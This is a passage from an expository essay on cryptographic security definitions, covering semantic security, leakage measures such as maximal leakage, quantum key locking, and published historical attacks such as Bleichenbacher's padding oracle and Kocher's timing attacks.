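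### A scheme and a reduction

Goldwasser and Micali built a scheme to satisfy the definition, using a problem in number theory that Gauss discussed in 1801. A number is a quadratic residue modulo n if it is the remainder when some square is divided by n. If n is the product of two large primes, anyone who knows the primes can easily recognize quadratic residues. Without the primes, a quick test identifies half of the candidates as non-residues, but nobody knows an efficient way to sort the rest, half of which are residues.

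The public key consists of n and one non-residue y that passes the quick test. To encrypt a 0, the sender picks a random x and sends x² mod n, which is a residue. To encrypt a 1, the sender sends yx² mod n, which is a non-residue. With n = 77 and y = 6, the scheme works like this:

| Random x | Encryption of 0 | Encryption of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 24 |
| 5 | 25 | 73 |
| 10 | 23 | 61 |

Each bit has 15 possible ciphertexts here, and an astronomical number when n is large. The receiver knows that 77 = 7 × 11 and can decrypt 61 by dividing it by 7. The remainder is 5, which is not a square modulo 7, so the bit was 1. The scheme is wasteful because it turns every bit into a number as long as n.

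The proof that the scheme is secure is a reduction, which shows how to turn any successful adversary into a method for solving a problem believed to be hard. Barak describes this as the standard way to prove security throughout cryptography. The proof doesn't depend on how the adversary works, and can treat it as a black box that takes a ciphertext and returns an answer.

For one-bit messages, the reduction is almost immediate. Telling an encryption of 0 from an encryption of 1 is the same task as telling residues from non-residues, so an adversary who is right 51 percent of the time at the first is right 51 percent of the time at the second. Goldwasser and Micali showed how to amplify this small advantage. Their method classifies a number q by multiplying it by many random squares and asking the adversary about each product. The products are random residues if q is a residue and random non-residues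 if it is not. Suppose the adversary answers "residue" for 51 percent of residues and 49 percent of non-residues. After 40,000 questions, the share of "residue" answers shows whether q is a residue, with an error rate of about 3 in 100,000. Anyone who could predict encrypted bits slightly better than chance could therefore classify any q almost perfectly.

The scheme's security depends on the adversary's limited computing power. The public key and the ciphertext together determine the message, because someone with unlimited time could factor n and decrypt. For an observer who knows the public key, the mutual information between message and ciphertext is therefore as large as it can be, so by this measure the scheme leaks the entire message. Semantic security instead limits what an efficient adversary can do with that information.

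### The hybrid argument

Real messages have more than one bit, and people send more than one message. The hybrid argument extends a proof about one encryption to many encryptions by changing them one at a time.

Goldwasser and Micali used an early form of it, which they called a sampling walk. Suppose an adversary answers 1 for 20 percent of the encryptions of 0000 and 80 percent of the encryptions of 1011. The proof moves from one message to the other by changing one bit at a time:

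0000 → 1000 → 1010 → 1011.

The adversary's rate of answering 1 rises by 60 percentage points over three steps, so it must rise by at least 20 points in one of them. The messages before and after that step differ in a single bit. Someone can test whether an unknown ciphertext contains a 0 or a 1 by putting it in that position, encrypting the other three bits correctly and seeing how the adversary responds.

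The same argument works for whole messages. Suppose a sender encrypts either every message on list A or every message on list B, and each list has 2²⁰ messages, a little over a million. Let H₀ be the sequence of ciphertexts for list A. Replace its ciphertexts one by one with ciphertexts for the messages on list B to obtain H₁, H₂ and so on, until the last sequence contains only messages from list B. Neighboring sequences differ in one ciphertext. If no efficient adversary can tell a single pair of encryptions apart with an advantage above 2⁻⁶⁰, the advantage for the complete lists is at most

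2²⁰ × 2⁻⁶⁰ = 2⁻⁴⁰,

or about one in a trillion. If it were larger, at least one step would contribute more than 2⁻⁶⁰, and the adversary could be converted into one that breaks a single encryption.

The new adversary in this conversion has to produce the other million or so ciphertexts, which it can do because the encryption key is public. The limit of 2⁻⁶⁰ must therefore hold even against an adversary with enough time to do this. The bound also grows with the number of messages. For 2⁶⁰ messages it would be 1, which guarantees nothing, so designers choose a single-message limit small enough to keep the bound useful for all the messages they expect.

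### Protecting every function of the message

Goldwasser and Micali's definition of semantic security covers every function f of the message, so nobody has to decide which facts about the message are sensitive. The color of a card is one such function, and so is every combination of facts that an attacker might find useful in the future. A designer who tried to list the sensitive facts might include names, dates and amounts of money, but would omit whatever nobody had thought of, such as whether two paragraphs have the same author. An attacker could then look for the omitted facts. The list would be another proxy, like the radio engineers' list of statistics.

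They meant "every" literally. They wrote that the function "need not be fast computable or even recursive", so there may be no algorithm that computes it. For example, if the message is a computer program, f(M) could be whether the program ever stops. No algorithm can decide this for all programs, even when given the unencrypted program, but an adversary can still guess, and the ciphertext must not make the guesses noticeably more accurate.

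Dodis and Ruhl thought this went too far. They asked how a guess would help an adversary who couldn't check it, and limited f to functions whose values an efficient algorithm can verify. An adversary could use an uncheckable guess, for example by betting on an event that others will observe later. But this restriction doesn't change which ciphers are secure. Protecting only the checkable functions is enough to make any two messages indistinguishable, since it is easy to check which of two known messages someone has named. Indistinguishability then protects all the other functions.

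The function f does not appear in the game. If an adversary cannot tell any two messages apart, it cannot detect any fact on which they differ. The game therefore replaces a claim about all facts with a claim about pairs of messages, which can be handled in a proof. There is no need to separate harmful facts from harmless ones, because the sender wants an eavesdropper to learn nothing about the content. Some alignment researchers have similarly tried to limit an AI system's effect on every possible goal instead of naming the goals that matter.

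### What remains unproven

The one-time pad is secure without any assumptions. Goldwasser and Micali's scheme is secure if recognizing quadratic residues is hard, but nobody has proved that recognizing them is hard. They acknowledged that complexity theory, which studies how much computation is needed to solve problems, had made little progress on proofs of this kind.

The gap affects every cipher whose key is shorter than its message. Barak calls the underlying assumption the cipher conjecture. It holds that some efficient, computationally secure scheme can encrypt n + 1 bits with an n-bit key. Cryptographers can turn any such scheme into one that encrypts messages of any polynomial length. Proving the conjecture would also show that P ≠ NP, meaning that some problems whose solutions are easy to check are hard to solve. If P equaled NP, an attacker could search for keys efficiently, and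 no secure scheme with short keys could exist. The conjecture could still be false if P ≠ NP, because a problem can be hard in its worst cases and easy on the random ones that ciphers use.

The evidence for the conjecture is partly that known attacks have failed, which is the same kind of evidence people once had for the Vigenère cipher. Barak points out that governments and others have had strong reasons to break the popular ciphers and, as far as anyone knows, have found no significant break. Reductions make this evidence more valuable. Carroll's confidence in his cipher depended on earlier attempts to break that cipher, but a reduction lets a new scheme benefit from all the work mathematicians have done on an old problem. It also gives attackers a target, since a fast way to solve the problem may break every scheme that depends on it.

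A failed assumption does not discredit the definition. In 1994, Peter Shor showed that a large quantum computer could factor numbers efficiently, which would also let it decrypt Goldwasser and Micali's scheme. Cryptographers responded by looking for other hard problems on which to base schemes with the same kind of security. *A Graduate Course in Applied Cryptography* (Boneh and Shoup, 2023) devotes a chapter to one of the leading candidates, schemes based on lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions.

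## Why almost no leakage is harder to define than none

A one-time pad made with a fair coin leaks nothing, but every physical device leaks at least a little. TLW, a commenter on Wentworth's essay, raised this as an objection to its radio example. Any two objects affect each other at least slightly, if only through gravity, so the mutual information between a device's internal signals and the outside world is never quite zero. TLW added that engineers couldn't confirm a value of zero even if it occurred, because they can take only a finite number of measurements.

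TLW gives the example of tossing two independent fair coins three times each and getting heads, heads, tails from both. Someone who estimated the probabilities from these tosses would conclude that the coins always agree and calculate a mutual information of 0.92 bits. More tosses improve the estimate. After 1,000 tosses, it is usually below 0.001 bits but almost never exactly zero.

Wentworth replied with the 2ε bound, which shows that if a proxy's error is at most ε for every option, the option that maximizes the proxy has a true value within 2ε of the best. A small average error is not enough. Suppose a proxy is exactly right about 999,999 options, whose true values lie between 0 and 1, but gives a score of 2 to one more option whose true value is 0. Its average error is only 0.000002. Someone who picks the highest-scoring of ten random options will almost never come across the bad one,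 but a search through all million will always choose it.

A small leak is acceptable only if it is harmless whatever the secret is, whatever the attacker wants to know about it, and however people later use it. Whether a leak that measures as small meets this condition depends on the measure. The choice of measure hardly matters at zero, because most reasonable measures are zero exactly when the secret and the signal are independent. Above zero, two measures can give very different values for the same device, and cryptographers have had to replace several respected definitions of "almost none".

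### Two programs with similar leakage

The computer scientist Geoffrey Smith published an example of such a disagreement in 2009, and *Quantitative security* (2025), a set of course slides from Aarhus University, reproduces it. The secret S is a random number of 8k bits, and the attacker sees only a program's output.

- Program A outputs S if S is a multiple of 8, and outputs 1 otherwise.
- Program B outputs the last k + 1 bits of S.

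Neither program tosses coins, so the mutual information between the secret and the output is simply the entropy of the output. For B this is k + 1 bits. Program A outputs 1 with probability 7/8 and each multiple of 8 with probability 2⁻⁸ᵏ, which gives

(7/8) log₂(8/7) + (1/8) · 8k ≈ k + 0.17 bits.

By this measure A is slightly safer than B. For a 64-bit secret, where k = 8, A leaks 8.17 bits and B leaks 9; *Quantitative Security Analysis for Multi-threaded Programs* (2013) gives the same figure for A. But an attacker who watches A learns the whole secret one time in eight, while an attacker who watches B still has to guess the other 7k − 1 bits and has about a one in 36 quadrillion chance of getting them right in one try.

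The average number of guesses the attacker needs is just as misleading. It is about 7 × 10¹⁸ with A, because the attacker usually learns almost nothing, and about 2 × 10¹⁶ with B. So A looks several hundred times safer by this measure too, even though the attacker often needs only one guess with A.

Mutual information is an average, and A's average is low because A leaks 64 bits one time in eight and next to nothing otherwise. *Quantifying information flow in interactive systems* (2019) points out that an average is the right quantity for Shannon's theory of communication, in which a sender uses a noisy channel many times. But an attacker may see only one output, and one lucky output can be enough to steal a key.

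### Maximal leakage

In *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage*, Issa, Wagner and Kamath (2018) proposed a measure based on the attacker's guesses. Let X be the sensitive data and Y what the attacker observes. The attacker wants to guess some quantity U that depends on X, possibly with some randomness, and the designer doesn't know which quantity. In one of their examples, X is the timing of somebody's keystrokes and U is the password they are typing.

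Maximal leakage is the largest possible value, over all choices of U, of

log₂ [ P(best guess of U is right after seeing Y) / P(best guess of U is right without Y) ].

If this is ℓ bits, seeing Y multiplies the attacker's chance of guessing any such U by at most 2^ℓ. Nobody could check every U one by one, but Issa and colleagues proved that the answer has a simple form:

L(X→Y) = log₂ Σ_y max_x P(y | x).

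The upper bound takes only a few lines. After seeing Y, the attacker names the most likely value of U, and is right with probability Σ_y max_u P(u, y). Each term in this sum satisfies

P(u, y) = Σ_x P(x) P(u | x) P(y | x) ≤ P(u) · max_x P(y | x).

The chance of success is at most max_u P(u) · Σ_y max_x P(y | x), where max_u P(u) is the chance of success without Y. This bound follows from replacing P(u) with its largest value and summing over y.

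If all values of X are equally likely, an attacker who guesses X reaches this bound. Otherwise, U may need to contain more detail than X. Suppose an office uses four equally likely passwords, and people type three of them slowly and one quickly. An eavesdropper hears the typing but misjudges its speed 30 percent of the time. Listening doesn't help the eavesdropper guess the speed, because "slow" is the best guess whatever the typing sounds like. But it raises the chance of guessing the password from 25 to 35 percent, a factor of 1.4, so the maximal leakage is log₂ 1.4, or 0.49 bits.

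For a program without randomness, every output that can occur has probability 1 for some secret, so the sum equals the number of possible outputs. With a 64-bit secret, A has 2⁶¹ + 1 possible outputs and B has 2⁹. Smith compared A with another program, C, which outputs all but the last three bits of the secret.

| Program | Mutual information | Chance of guessing S in one try | Maximal leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
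| A: S if it is a multiple of 8, otherwise 1 | 8.17 bits | 1/8 | 61 bits |
| B: the last 9 bits | 9 bits | 2⁻⁵⁵ | 9 bits |
| C: all but the last 3 bits | 61 bits | 1/8 | 61 bits |

Maximal leakage puts A far above B, as it should. It also gives A and C almost exactly the same score, although they are dangerous in different ways. C always narrows the secret down to eight values, so an attacker with eight guesses always succeeds against C but usually fails against A. Measuring the leakage of each output separately distinguishes the two. A's output multiplies the chance of a correct guess by 2⁶⁴ one time in eight and by only 8/7 the rest of the time, while every output of C multiplies it by 2⁶¹. *Maximal Guesswork Leakage* (2024) studies both a "pointwise" measure of this kind and an average one.

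*Algebraic Foundations for Information Theoretical, Probabilistic and Guessability measures of Information Flow* (2011) objected to Smith's argument because the ranking of the programs depends on how likely the secrets are. If S is never a multiple of 8, A always outputs 1 and reveals nothing about S, so B is the worse program. Maximal leakage handles this case correctly, with 0 bits for A and 8.8 for B, because it depends on which secrets are possible. But it does not depend on their probabilities, so A still scores 61 bits if multiples of 8 are possible but occur once in a trillion runs. The measure is pessimistic here because it does not require knowing the distribution.

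Issa and colleagues showed that the formula stays the same if the attacker picks U after seeing Y, makes several guesses or needs only an approximate answer. They also proved that maximal leakage is never smaller than mutual information and can exceed it by any factor. For example, if noise flips a random bit 49 percent of the time, the mutual information is 0.0003 bits and the maximal leakage is 0.029 bits, about a hundred times as much.

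Maximal leakage measures the improvement in the attacker's chances as a ratio, whereas semantic security uses the difference. If a leak raises the chance of guessing a password from one in a trillion to one in a million, the difference is negligible but the ratio is a million. Issa and colleagues think the ratio is usually better for secrets that are hard to guess, but a leak of ℓ bits also limits the difference to at most 1 − 2^−ℓ. Issa and colleagues cite a survey that lists more than eighty leakage metrics, and researchers are still adding more. *Bounds on Maximal Leakage over Bayesian Networks* (2025) cites pointwise, binary and "tunable" relatives of maximal leakage.

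Their results also bear on TLW's claim about samples. To estimate maximal leakage from data, engineers must know a lower limit θ on the probability of the rarest secret, and the number of samples they need grows at least in proportion to

|Y| / (θ log |Y|),

where |Y| is the number of possible outputs. For a black box with as many secrets and outputs as program A, this is on the order of 2¹²⁰ runs. With a smaller θ the number is larger still, because a secret that never came up in testing might produce an output that gives it away.

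TLW was therefore right that measurements alone can't certify such a device. But anyone who can read A's source code can quickly count its outputs. Someone in the discussion made a similar point by analogy. No general method can decide whether an arbitrary program will stop, yet programmers routinely write programs that do. TLW answered that people have no source code for physical systems, only samples of their behavior. Another commenter thought this too strict, since engineers know a good deal about their hardware and work with tolerances. The commenter added that a thick enough lead wall will bring a radio leak below any chosen level. This seems right for radio leaks, but it assumes that someone has chosen a level and knows what it protects against.

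### Leakage per bit

Wyner's wiretap channel shows how hard it can be to choose an acceptable level of leakage. In the 1970s, Aaron Wyner studied a sender whose signal reaches the intended receiver more clearly than it reaches an eavesdropper. The sender and receiver share no key, and the eavesdropper has unlimited computing power, so secrecy depends entirely on the extra noise in the eavesdropper's signal.

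Noise can be very effective. Suppose the receiver's line is perfect and the eavesdropper's line flips each bit 10 percent of the time. To send one secret bit, the sender picks 100 random bits whose XOR equals it. The receiver computes the XOR and recovers the secret. The eavesdropper gets the same answer only if an even number of flips occurred, which has probability

1/2 + ½ · (0.8)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 1/2 + 10⁻¹⁰.

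Wyner called a scheme secure if the leakage per message bit tends to zero, that is, if I(M;Z)/m → 0, where m is the length of the message M in bits and Z is what the eavesdropper receives. A scheme can satisfy this definition even if its total leakage keeps growing as messages get longer. Suppose a scheme sends the first √m bits in the clear and protects the rest perfectly. For a message of a million bits, it reveals 1,000 bits, or 0.1 percent. For a message of a hundred million bits, the rate falls to 0.01 percent, but the scheme reveals 10,000 bits, which could easily include a password.

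*Security in Quantum Cryptography* (2021), a review article, credits Ueli Maurer in 1994 and Maurer and Stefan Wolf in 2000 with recognizing that a vanishing leakage rate is not enough. The stronger condition, now called strong secrecy, requires the total leakage I(M;Z) to tend to zero.

### Messages that are not random

Strong secrecy had a further weakness, which Bellare, Tessaro and Vardy set out to repair in *A Cryptographic Treatment of the Wiretap Channel* (2012). Researchers working on wiretap channels calculated the leakage for a uniformly random message, but real messages, such as votes, exam scores or English text, are not uniformly random. Some researchers defended the assumption by arguing that senders compress their messages first, but compression cannot make a vote uniformly random, because a message with two possible values still has two after compression.

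Bellare and colleagues built a scheme that passes the uniform test and fails badly in practice. A simplified version starts with a perfect scheme and adds one bit to every ciphertext. If the message is all zeros the extra bit is 0, if it is all ones the extra bit is 1, and for any other message it is a coin toss. With random 128-bit messages, the extra bit depends on the message in only two cases out of 2¹²⁸, so the mutual information is 2⁻¹²⁷ bits. But if a voting system encodes "no" as all zeros and "yes" as all ones, the eavesdropper can read every vote. (In the full version, the scheme repeats the extra bit often enough to survive the noise.)

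They proposed to take the worst case over all distributions of the message:

Adv_mis = max over M of I(M;Z).

In the voting example this is at least 1 bit. Shannon's definition of perfect secrecy already covered every message distribution, and Bellare and colleagues found it curious that wiretap researchers had dropped this requirement. The uniform test is enough for some schemes with a particular linear structure, when the eavesdropper's noise is symmetric.

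Considering the worst case also corrects the ranking of Smith's programs. If S is always a multiple of 8, A reveals all 61 unknown bits of S, whereas B reveals at most 9 bits under any distribution. Mutual information ranked the programs wrongly because Smith assumed a uniform secret, which made A's dangerous outputs fairly rare.

### When small mutual information is enough

Even with this repair, it isn't obvious that low mutual information guarantees semantic security. Mutual information is an average number of bits, while semantic security limits how well an attacker can guess facts about the message.

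Pinsker's inequality connects the two. It uses the statistical distance between two probability distributions P and Q,

SD(P, Q) = ½ Σ_x |P(x) − Q(x)|,

which is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q can give to the same event. Let J be the actual joint distribution of M and Z, and let J₀ be the distribution they would have if they were independent but otherwise unchanged. Pinsker's inequality then gives

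I(M;Z) ≥ 2 · SD(J, J₀)².

Under J₀ the signal is independent of the message, so an attacker who sees it guesses no better than one who doesn't. A correct guess is an event, so its probability under J can be higher by at most SD(J, J₀), which is at most √(I(M;Z)/2). This bound holds for guesses about any fact about the message and for any amount of computation, as long as the mutual information was calculated for the messages' actual distribution.

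To cover every distribution, Bellare and colleagues applied the inequality to the game with two chosen messages, m₀ and m₁. If M is one of the two with equal probability, SD(J, J₀) is half the statistical distance between the signals that m₀ and m₁ produce. That distance is the attacker's distinguishing advantage, Adv_ds, on a scale where always being right counts as 1. Substituting into Pinsker's inequality gives Adv_mis ≥ ½ Adv_ds², or

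Adv_ds ≤ √(2 · Adv_mis).

The semantic-security advantage is at most Adv_ds, so the same limit applies to it. *Bounds on the Statistical Leakage-Resilience of Shamir's Secret Sharing* (2024) still uses this chain of inequalities to study how much information leaked data reveals about a secret split into shares.

The square root makes the guarantee weaker than it first appears:

| Worst-case mutual information | Limit on the attacker's advantage |
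|---|---|
| 0.5 bits | 1 (no protection) |
| 0.01 bits | 0.14 |
| 0.000001 bits | 0.0014 |
| 2⁻⁸¹ bits | 2⁻⁴⁰ |

A designer who wants an advantage below 2⁻⁴⁰ should therefore limit leakage to about 2⁻⁸¹ bits. No better proof could remove the square root from this bound. With the noise that flips a bit 49 percent of the time, for example, the mutual information is 0.00029 bits, so the advantage can be at most 0.024, and it is actually 0.02.

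Bellare and colleagues also proved a bound in the other direction. If Adv_ds is ε and the ciphertext has c bits, Adv_mis is at most 2ε log₂(2ᶜ/ε). For c = 1,000 and ε = 2⁻⁴⁰, this is about 2⁻²⁹ bits. A scheme therefore meets one definition exactly when it meets the other, except in unnatural cases where ciphertext length grows extremely fast compared with the fall in ε. So mutual information captures secrecy if designers use the total instead of the rate, allow for every distribution of messages and make the result far smaller than one bit.

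### A secure key that fails in use

All of these proofs assume that the attacker holds ordinary data. In quantum key distribution, two people create a shared secret key by exchanging quantum signals, and an eavesdropper may store part of the signal and decide later how to measure it. Researchers used to consider the key secure if the eavesdropper's accessible information was small. Accessible information is the largest mutual information between the key and the result of any measurement the eavesdropper could make.

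*Locking of accessible information and implications for the security of quantum cryptography* (König, Renner and colleagues, 2007) describes a key that meets this definition and is still unsafe to use. The eavesdropper holds m quantum bits and can measure each along any of three directions, with a result of +1 or −1. A list Y names one direction for each quantum bit. An eavesdropper who knows Y and measures accordingly can multiply the results to learn a secret bit X with certainty. If even one direction is wrong, the results are random, and the eavesdropper cannot try again because the measurement has disturbed the quantum bits. Without Y, no measurement reveals more than (2/3)^(m/2) bits about X and Y together.

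Now suppose that the first n − 1 bits of an n-bit key encode Y and the last bit is X. For a 256-bit key, the accessible information is less than 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ bits. The two users encrypt a message with this key as a one-time pad. If the eavesdropper already knows all of the message except its last bit, because it is a standard letter that ends in a yes or a no, the attack takes four steps:

1. XOR the known part of the message with the ciphertext to obtain the first n − 1 bits of the key.
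2. Decode them to obtain Y.
3. Measure the stored quantum bits along the directions in Y to obtain X, the last bit of the key.
4. XOR X with the last bit of the ciphertext to read the answer.

This is called locking, because the information about X is present all along but inaccessible without Y. Ordinary data can't behave in this way. If the eavesdropper's data is a classical variable Z, the leakage about the key S₁…Sₙ splits into two parts:

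I(S₁…Sₙ; Z) = I(S₁…Sₙ₋₁; Z) + I(Sₙ; Z | S₁…Sₙ₋₁).

In the classical case, the total leakage about a key is the leakage about every bit but the last, plus the leakage about the last bit to someone who knows the others. Neither part can be negative, so if the total is at most ε, the leakage about the last bit is at most ε even to someone who has learned all the others. This rule can fail for accessible information in the quantum case, because the best measurement can depend on whether the eavesdropper already knows the other bits. Accessible information assumes that the eavesdropper measures before anyone uses the key, but a real eavesdropper can wait until part of the key is revealed and then choose a measurement.

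The flaw was in the definition and did not necessarily make existing systems insecure. According to *Composability in quantum cryptography* (2010), most original security proofs relied on a criterion that did not guarantee security once people used the key for something else. But König and colleagues note that some proofs already met a stronger standard, and others were easy to adapt. *Security in Quantum Cryptography* adds that accessible information is a sufficient criterion if the eavesdropper has no quantum memory and so can't delay measuring. Locking also does no harm if the accessible information is below 2⁻ⁿ, which is far smaller than designers normally required.

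The stronger definition, which several researchers introduced in 2005, compares the real situation with an ideal one. In the ideal situation, the key is uniformly random and independent of everything the eavesdropper holds. A key is ε-secure if

‖ρ_SE − ρ_U ⊗ ρ_E‖ ≤ ε,

where ρ_SE is the real joint state of the key and the eavesdropper's system, ρ_U ⊗ ρ_E is the ideal one, and the bars stand for the trace distance, the quantum counterpart of statistical distance. No physical operation can increase this distance. Encrypting a message with the key, revealing part of the message and measuring the stored system are all physical operations, so whatever the users and the eavesdropper do next, the outcome stays within ε of what would have happened with a perfect key.

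## What "any adversary" includes and leaves out

In a security definition, "any adversary" means any strategy that uses only what the definition allows the adversary to see and do. Shannon's theorem about the one-time pad, for example, covers every method of analyzing a ciphertext, but it doesn't cover a spy who photographs the pad.

### The parts of a threat model

Cryptographers set these limits in a threat model. It states the adversary's goal, which determines what counts as a break, and the adversary's resources, usually computing time. It also fixes the interface, meaning everything the adversary may see, choose or query. Perfect secrecy and the indistinguishability game differ in all three respects:

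| | Perfect secrecy | Indistinguishability game |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Learn anything that changes the probabilities of the messages | Tell which of two messages the challenger encrypted, noticeably better than by guessing |
| Interface | The ciphertext | The public key, two messages of the adversary's choice and the ciphertext of one of them |
| Resources | Unlimited | Time polynomial in the key length |

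The table omits the adversary's strategy because both definitions leave it open. Goldreich (2006) argues in *On Post-Modern Cryptography* that this is the only sensible approach, because the adversary acts after the designer has finished, and usually in a way the designer did not expect. He concludes that a designer can justify assumptions only about the adversary's computing power.

This is too strong if taken literally, because every definition in the table also assumes an interface. Goldreich allows for this later in the essay, when he says that writing a definition includes specifying the adversary's abilities. A proof about the cipher can't show whether a real attacker is limited to those abilities, because that depends on the chip, the office and the staff.

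### An unlisted second output

Suppose a device holds an n-bit secret S. It tosses a fair coin n times to make a key K and emits C = S ⊕ K. This is a one-time pad, so I(S;C) = 0 and no analysis of C reveals anything about S.

Now suppose the device also emits K, perhaps through a hum in its power supply that nobody thought to measure. If S = 1011 and K = 0110, the first output is C = 1101, and an attacker who hears the hum can recover the whole secret by computing 1101 ⊕ 0110 = 1011. The proof that no computation helps doesn't apply, because it assumes that everything the attacker produces depends on S only through C.

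As with the reused Soviet pads, checking each output separately would miss the leak, because I(S;K) is also 0. Together, the two outputs reveal all of S, so I(S;C,K) = H(S). Even if each bit of K read from the hum is wrong 10 percent of the time, the two outputs together reveal about 0.53 bits of information about each bit of a random S.

A commenter on Wentworth's essay used a similar distinction to explain what a true name could do for the radio engineers. The engineers can fail by overlooking an output or an interaction, such as the equipment's vibrations or a magnetic coupling between two parts they treat as independent. They can also fail by overlooking a way to exploit an output they know about, as they did with the fourth-order statistics. Zero mutual information rules out the second failure entirely, but only for the outputs the engineers considered.

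The commenter thought a true name would still help people search for missing outputs. Suppose engineers speed up a circuit that adds numbers, and its behavior now varies more with its inputs. Anyone who has the definition in mind will ask whether this variation carries information about the inputs to another part of the system. But the commenter conceded that a human attacker might still be able to exploit the remaining gap, and that this defense of true names fails if they are supposed to make a system safe against unlimited optimization.

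Cryptographers have repeatedly found that a definition's interface was narrower than the one real attackers had.

### Attackers who can ask for decryptions

Goldwasser and Micali's adversary can encrypt any message, because the key is public. Their scheme is therefore secure against chosen-plaintext attacks, in which the adversary obtains encryptions of messages it has chosen. When the key is secret, the definition's challenger supplies these encryptions. But an attacker can also send ciphertexts to a real recipient, who decrypts whatever arrives and reacts to it.

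The scheme fails completely against an attacker who sees decryptions, although its proof is correct. It encrypts a 1 as a non-residue, and multiplying a non-residue by a square gives another non-residue. Suppose the key is small, n = 77, and the attacker intercepts the ciphertext 61. Multiplying it by 4 gives 13 modulo 77, which is another encryption of the same bit. If the recipient decrypts 13 and reveals the result, the attacker learns the bit in 61.

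By the early 1990s, cryptographers had definitions that cover such attackers. The strongest is called chosen-ciphertext security. In its version of the indistinguishability game, the adversary has the same goal and resources as before, but it may also send the challenger any ciphertext except the one it is trying to identify and receive the decryption. It can do this as often as its computing time allows, both before and after it sees the challenge.

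Many people thought this excessive, since few attackers can use someone else's decryption device. Bleichenbacher (1998), in *Chosen Ciphertext Attacks Against Protocols Based on the RSA Encryption Standard PKCS #1*, showed that an attacker needs much less. PKCS #1 specifies how to pad a message before encrypting it with RSA. The padded message starts with the bytes 00 and 02, followed by at least eight random nonzero bytes, a zero byte and then the data. Many servers checked this format after decryption and sent an error message if it was wrong. The attacker therefore learned whether the padding was valid, which is one bit of information about each ciphertext.

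RSA lets an attacker multiply a hidden message by a number s without knowing the message. If c is the encryption of m, then c times the encryption of s is an encryption of s·m mod n. The attacker sends such products to the server and watches for the error message. If the padding is valid, the decrypted number lies in a known range, because its first two bytes are fixed.

To see how this reveals the message, let n = 10,403 and suppose the server accepts numbers from 2,000 to 2,999. The attacker intercepts a valid ciphertext of m = 2,345 and at first knows only that m is one of the 1,000 numbers in that range.

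1. The server rejects the products for s = 2 to 9 and accepts s = 10, because 23,450 mod 10,403 is 2,644.
2. The attacker now knows that 10m is between 2,000 and 2,999 more than some multiple of 10,403. Since 10m is between 20,000 and 29,990, this multiple must be 20,806, and m must lie between 2,281 and 2,380. That leaves 100 possibilities.
3. The next accepted value is s = 19. The same reasoning narrows m to the numbers from 2,296 to 2,347, which leaves 52.

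With real keys, the server accepts very few products at first. By Bleichenbacher's estimate, the first three acceptances take about a million queries for a 1024-bit key. After that, the attacker can choose s so that each acceptance roughly halves the range, and the rest of the attack takes about 11,000 more queries. In his tests on 512-bit and 1024-bit keys, the attack needed between 300,000 and two million queries.

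SSL 3.0, which protected web traffic at the time, used this padding. Hal Finney checked three SSL servers on Bleichenbacher's behalf. One verified only the padding format. Another made further checks but sent different error messages for different failures, which still allowed the attack. Only the third leaked nothing the attack could use. According to *New Attacks on PKCS#1 v1.5 Encryption* (2000), the standard then moved to version 2.0, and users who kept the old version received patches.

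Chosen-ciphertext security covers this attack without mentioning error messages. An adversary who receives full decryptions can check the padding itself, so it learns nothing new from an error message that depends only on the decrypted text. The definition therefore doesn't have to list the ways a server might react, much as semantic security doesn't have to list sensitive facts.

The definition doesn't cover reactions that depend on how the server carries out the decryption. Version 2.0 adopted a scheme designed to resist chosen-ciphertext attacks, but its layout made it easy for software to reveal which of two checks had failed. This was again enough for an attack, which needed far fewer queries than the earlier one. Bleichenbacher had already described a similar problem with servers that check the padding first and verify a signature only if the padding is valid. Such a server takes longer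 to reject a ciphertext with valid padding, so an attacker who times the responses can learn whether the padding is valid even if every error message is the same.

### Running time as an output

In the security games above, the adversary sees the challenger's answers but not how long they took to compute. Kocher (1996) showed in *Timing Attacks on Implementations of Diffie-Hellman, RSA, DSS, and Other Systems* that these times can reveal an entire secret key.

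Systems such as RSA compute yˣ mod n, where the attacker knows y and n, and x is the secret key. A simple program goes through x one bit at a time, squaring a running result at every step and also multiplying by y if the bit is 1. The time each multiplication takes varies slightly with the numbers involved.

An attacker who knows the first few bits of x can run the same steps and calculate how long the next multiplication would take for each y. If the next bit is 1, subtracting these times from the measured totals makes the totals less spread out, because it removes a real source of variation. If the bit is 0, the program skipped the multiplication, so subtracting its time makes the totals more spread out. The attacker then uses the same measurements to find the following bit. The attacker can also detect a mistake, because after a wrong bit no later guess reduces the spread.

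Kocher tested this on a 120-MHz Pentium computer, attacking a program that used a 256-bit secret exponent and handled two bits at a time. With 250 measurements, he expected the spread to favor a correct guess over an incorrect one 84 percent of the time, and he observed 88 percent. The attacker needs only about four times as much computation as the victim, not counting work wasted on wrong guesses.

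Some programs leak only a little information through timing. Kocher calculated that if the running time of DES, a widely used cipher, revealed how many bits of its 56-bit key are 1, an attacker would gain just under 4 bits of information on average. The attack on exponents reveals much more because each new y gives the attacker a different test of the same secret, and the attacker can combine the results.

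Adding random delays is a weak defense, since the attacker can average them out. If the natural variation is 10 milliseconds and the attack needs 1,000 measurements, delays that vary by a second raise the number to about ten million. Making every operation take the same time works in principle, but compilers, memory caches and processor instructions can reintroduce timing differences. Even if a timer holds back the answer, a change in the device's power consumption may reveal when the computation finishes.

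Kocher preferred blinding, in which the device multiplies the input by a secret random number before the computation and corrects the result afterward. The attacker then doesn't know the numbers that determine the multiplication times. He noted that blinding "does not provably prevent timing attacks", because a badly designed program could still reveal bits of the key through its running time.

His paper advised treating every channel out of the secure area as a risk, but gave no new security definition. Cryptographers later brought some of these channels into definitions. One approach lets the adversary see the program's sequence of instructions and memory addresses, and requires that this sequence not depend on the secret. Another, leakage resilience, lets the adversary learn a limited amount of information computed from the secret. The designer then doesn't have to name the physical channel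 but must bound how much information it carries, and engineers must check that bound on the actual device.

### Messages that depend on the key

In the indistinguishability game, the adversary chooses the messages without knowing the secret key. Shannon's proof for the one-time pad also requires the message to be independent of the key. The legitimate user knows the key and may encrypt the key itself, so this assumption can fail even though an attacker who knew the key would have no need to attack the cipher.

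Black, Rogaway and Shrimpton (2002), in *Encryption-Scheme Security in the Presence of Key-Dependent Messages*, showed how badly this can go. Take any secure scheme with a secret key K, and change it as follows:

- if the message is not K, output a 0 followed by the normal encryption;
- if the message is K, output a 1 followed by K itself, unencrypted.

The new scheme is still secure against chosen-plaintext attacks, because an adversary can reach the second case only by submitting K, which it has almost no chance of guessing. But if the user ever encrypts K, everyone who sees the ciphertext learns the key. A backup program could do this accidentally by encrypting a whole disk that contains the key.

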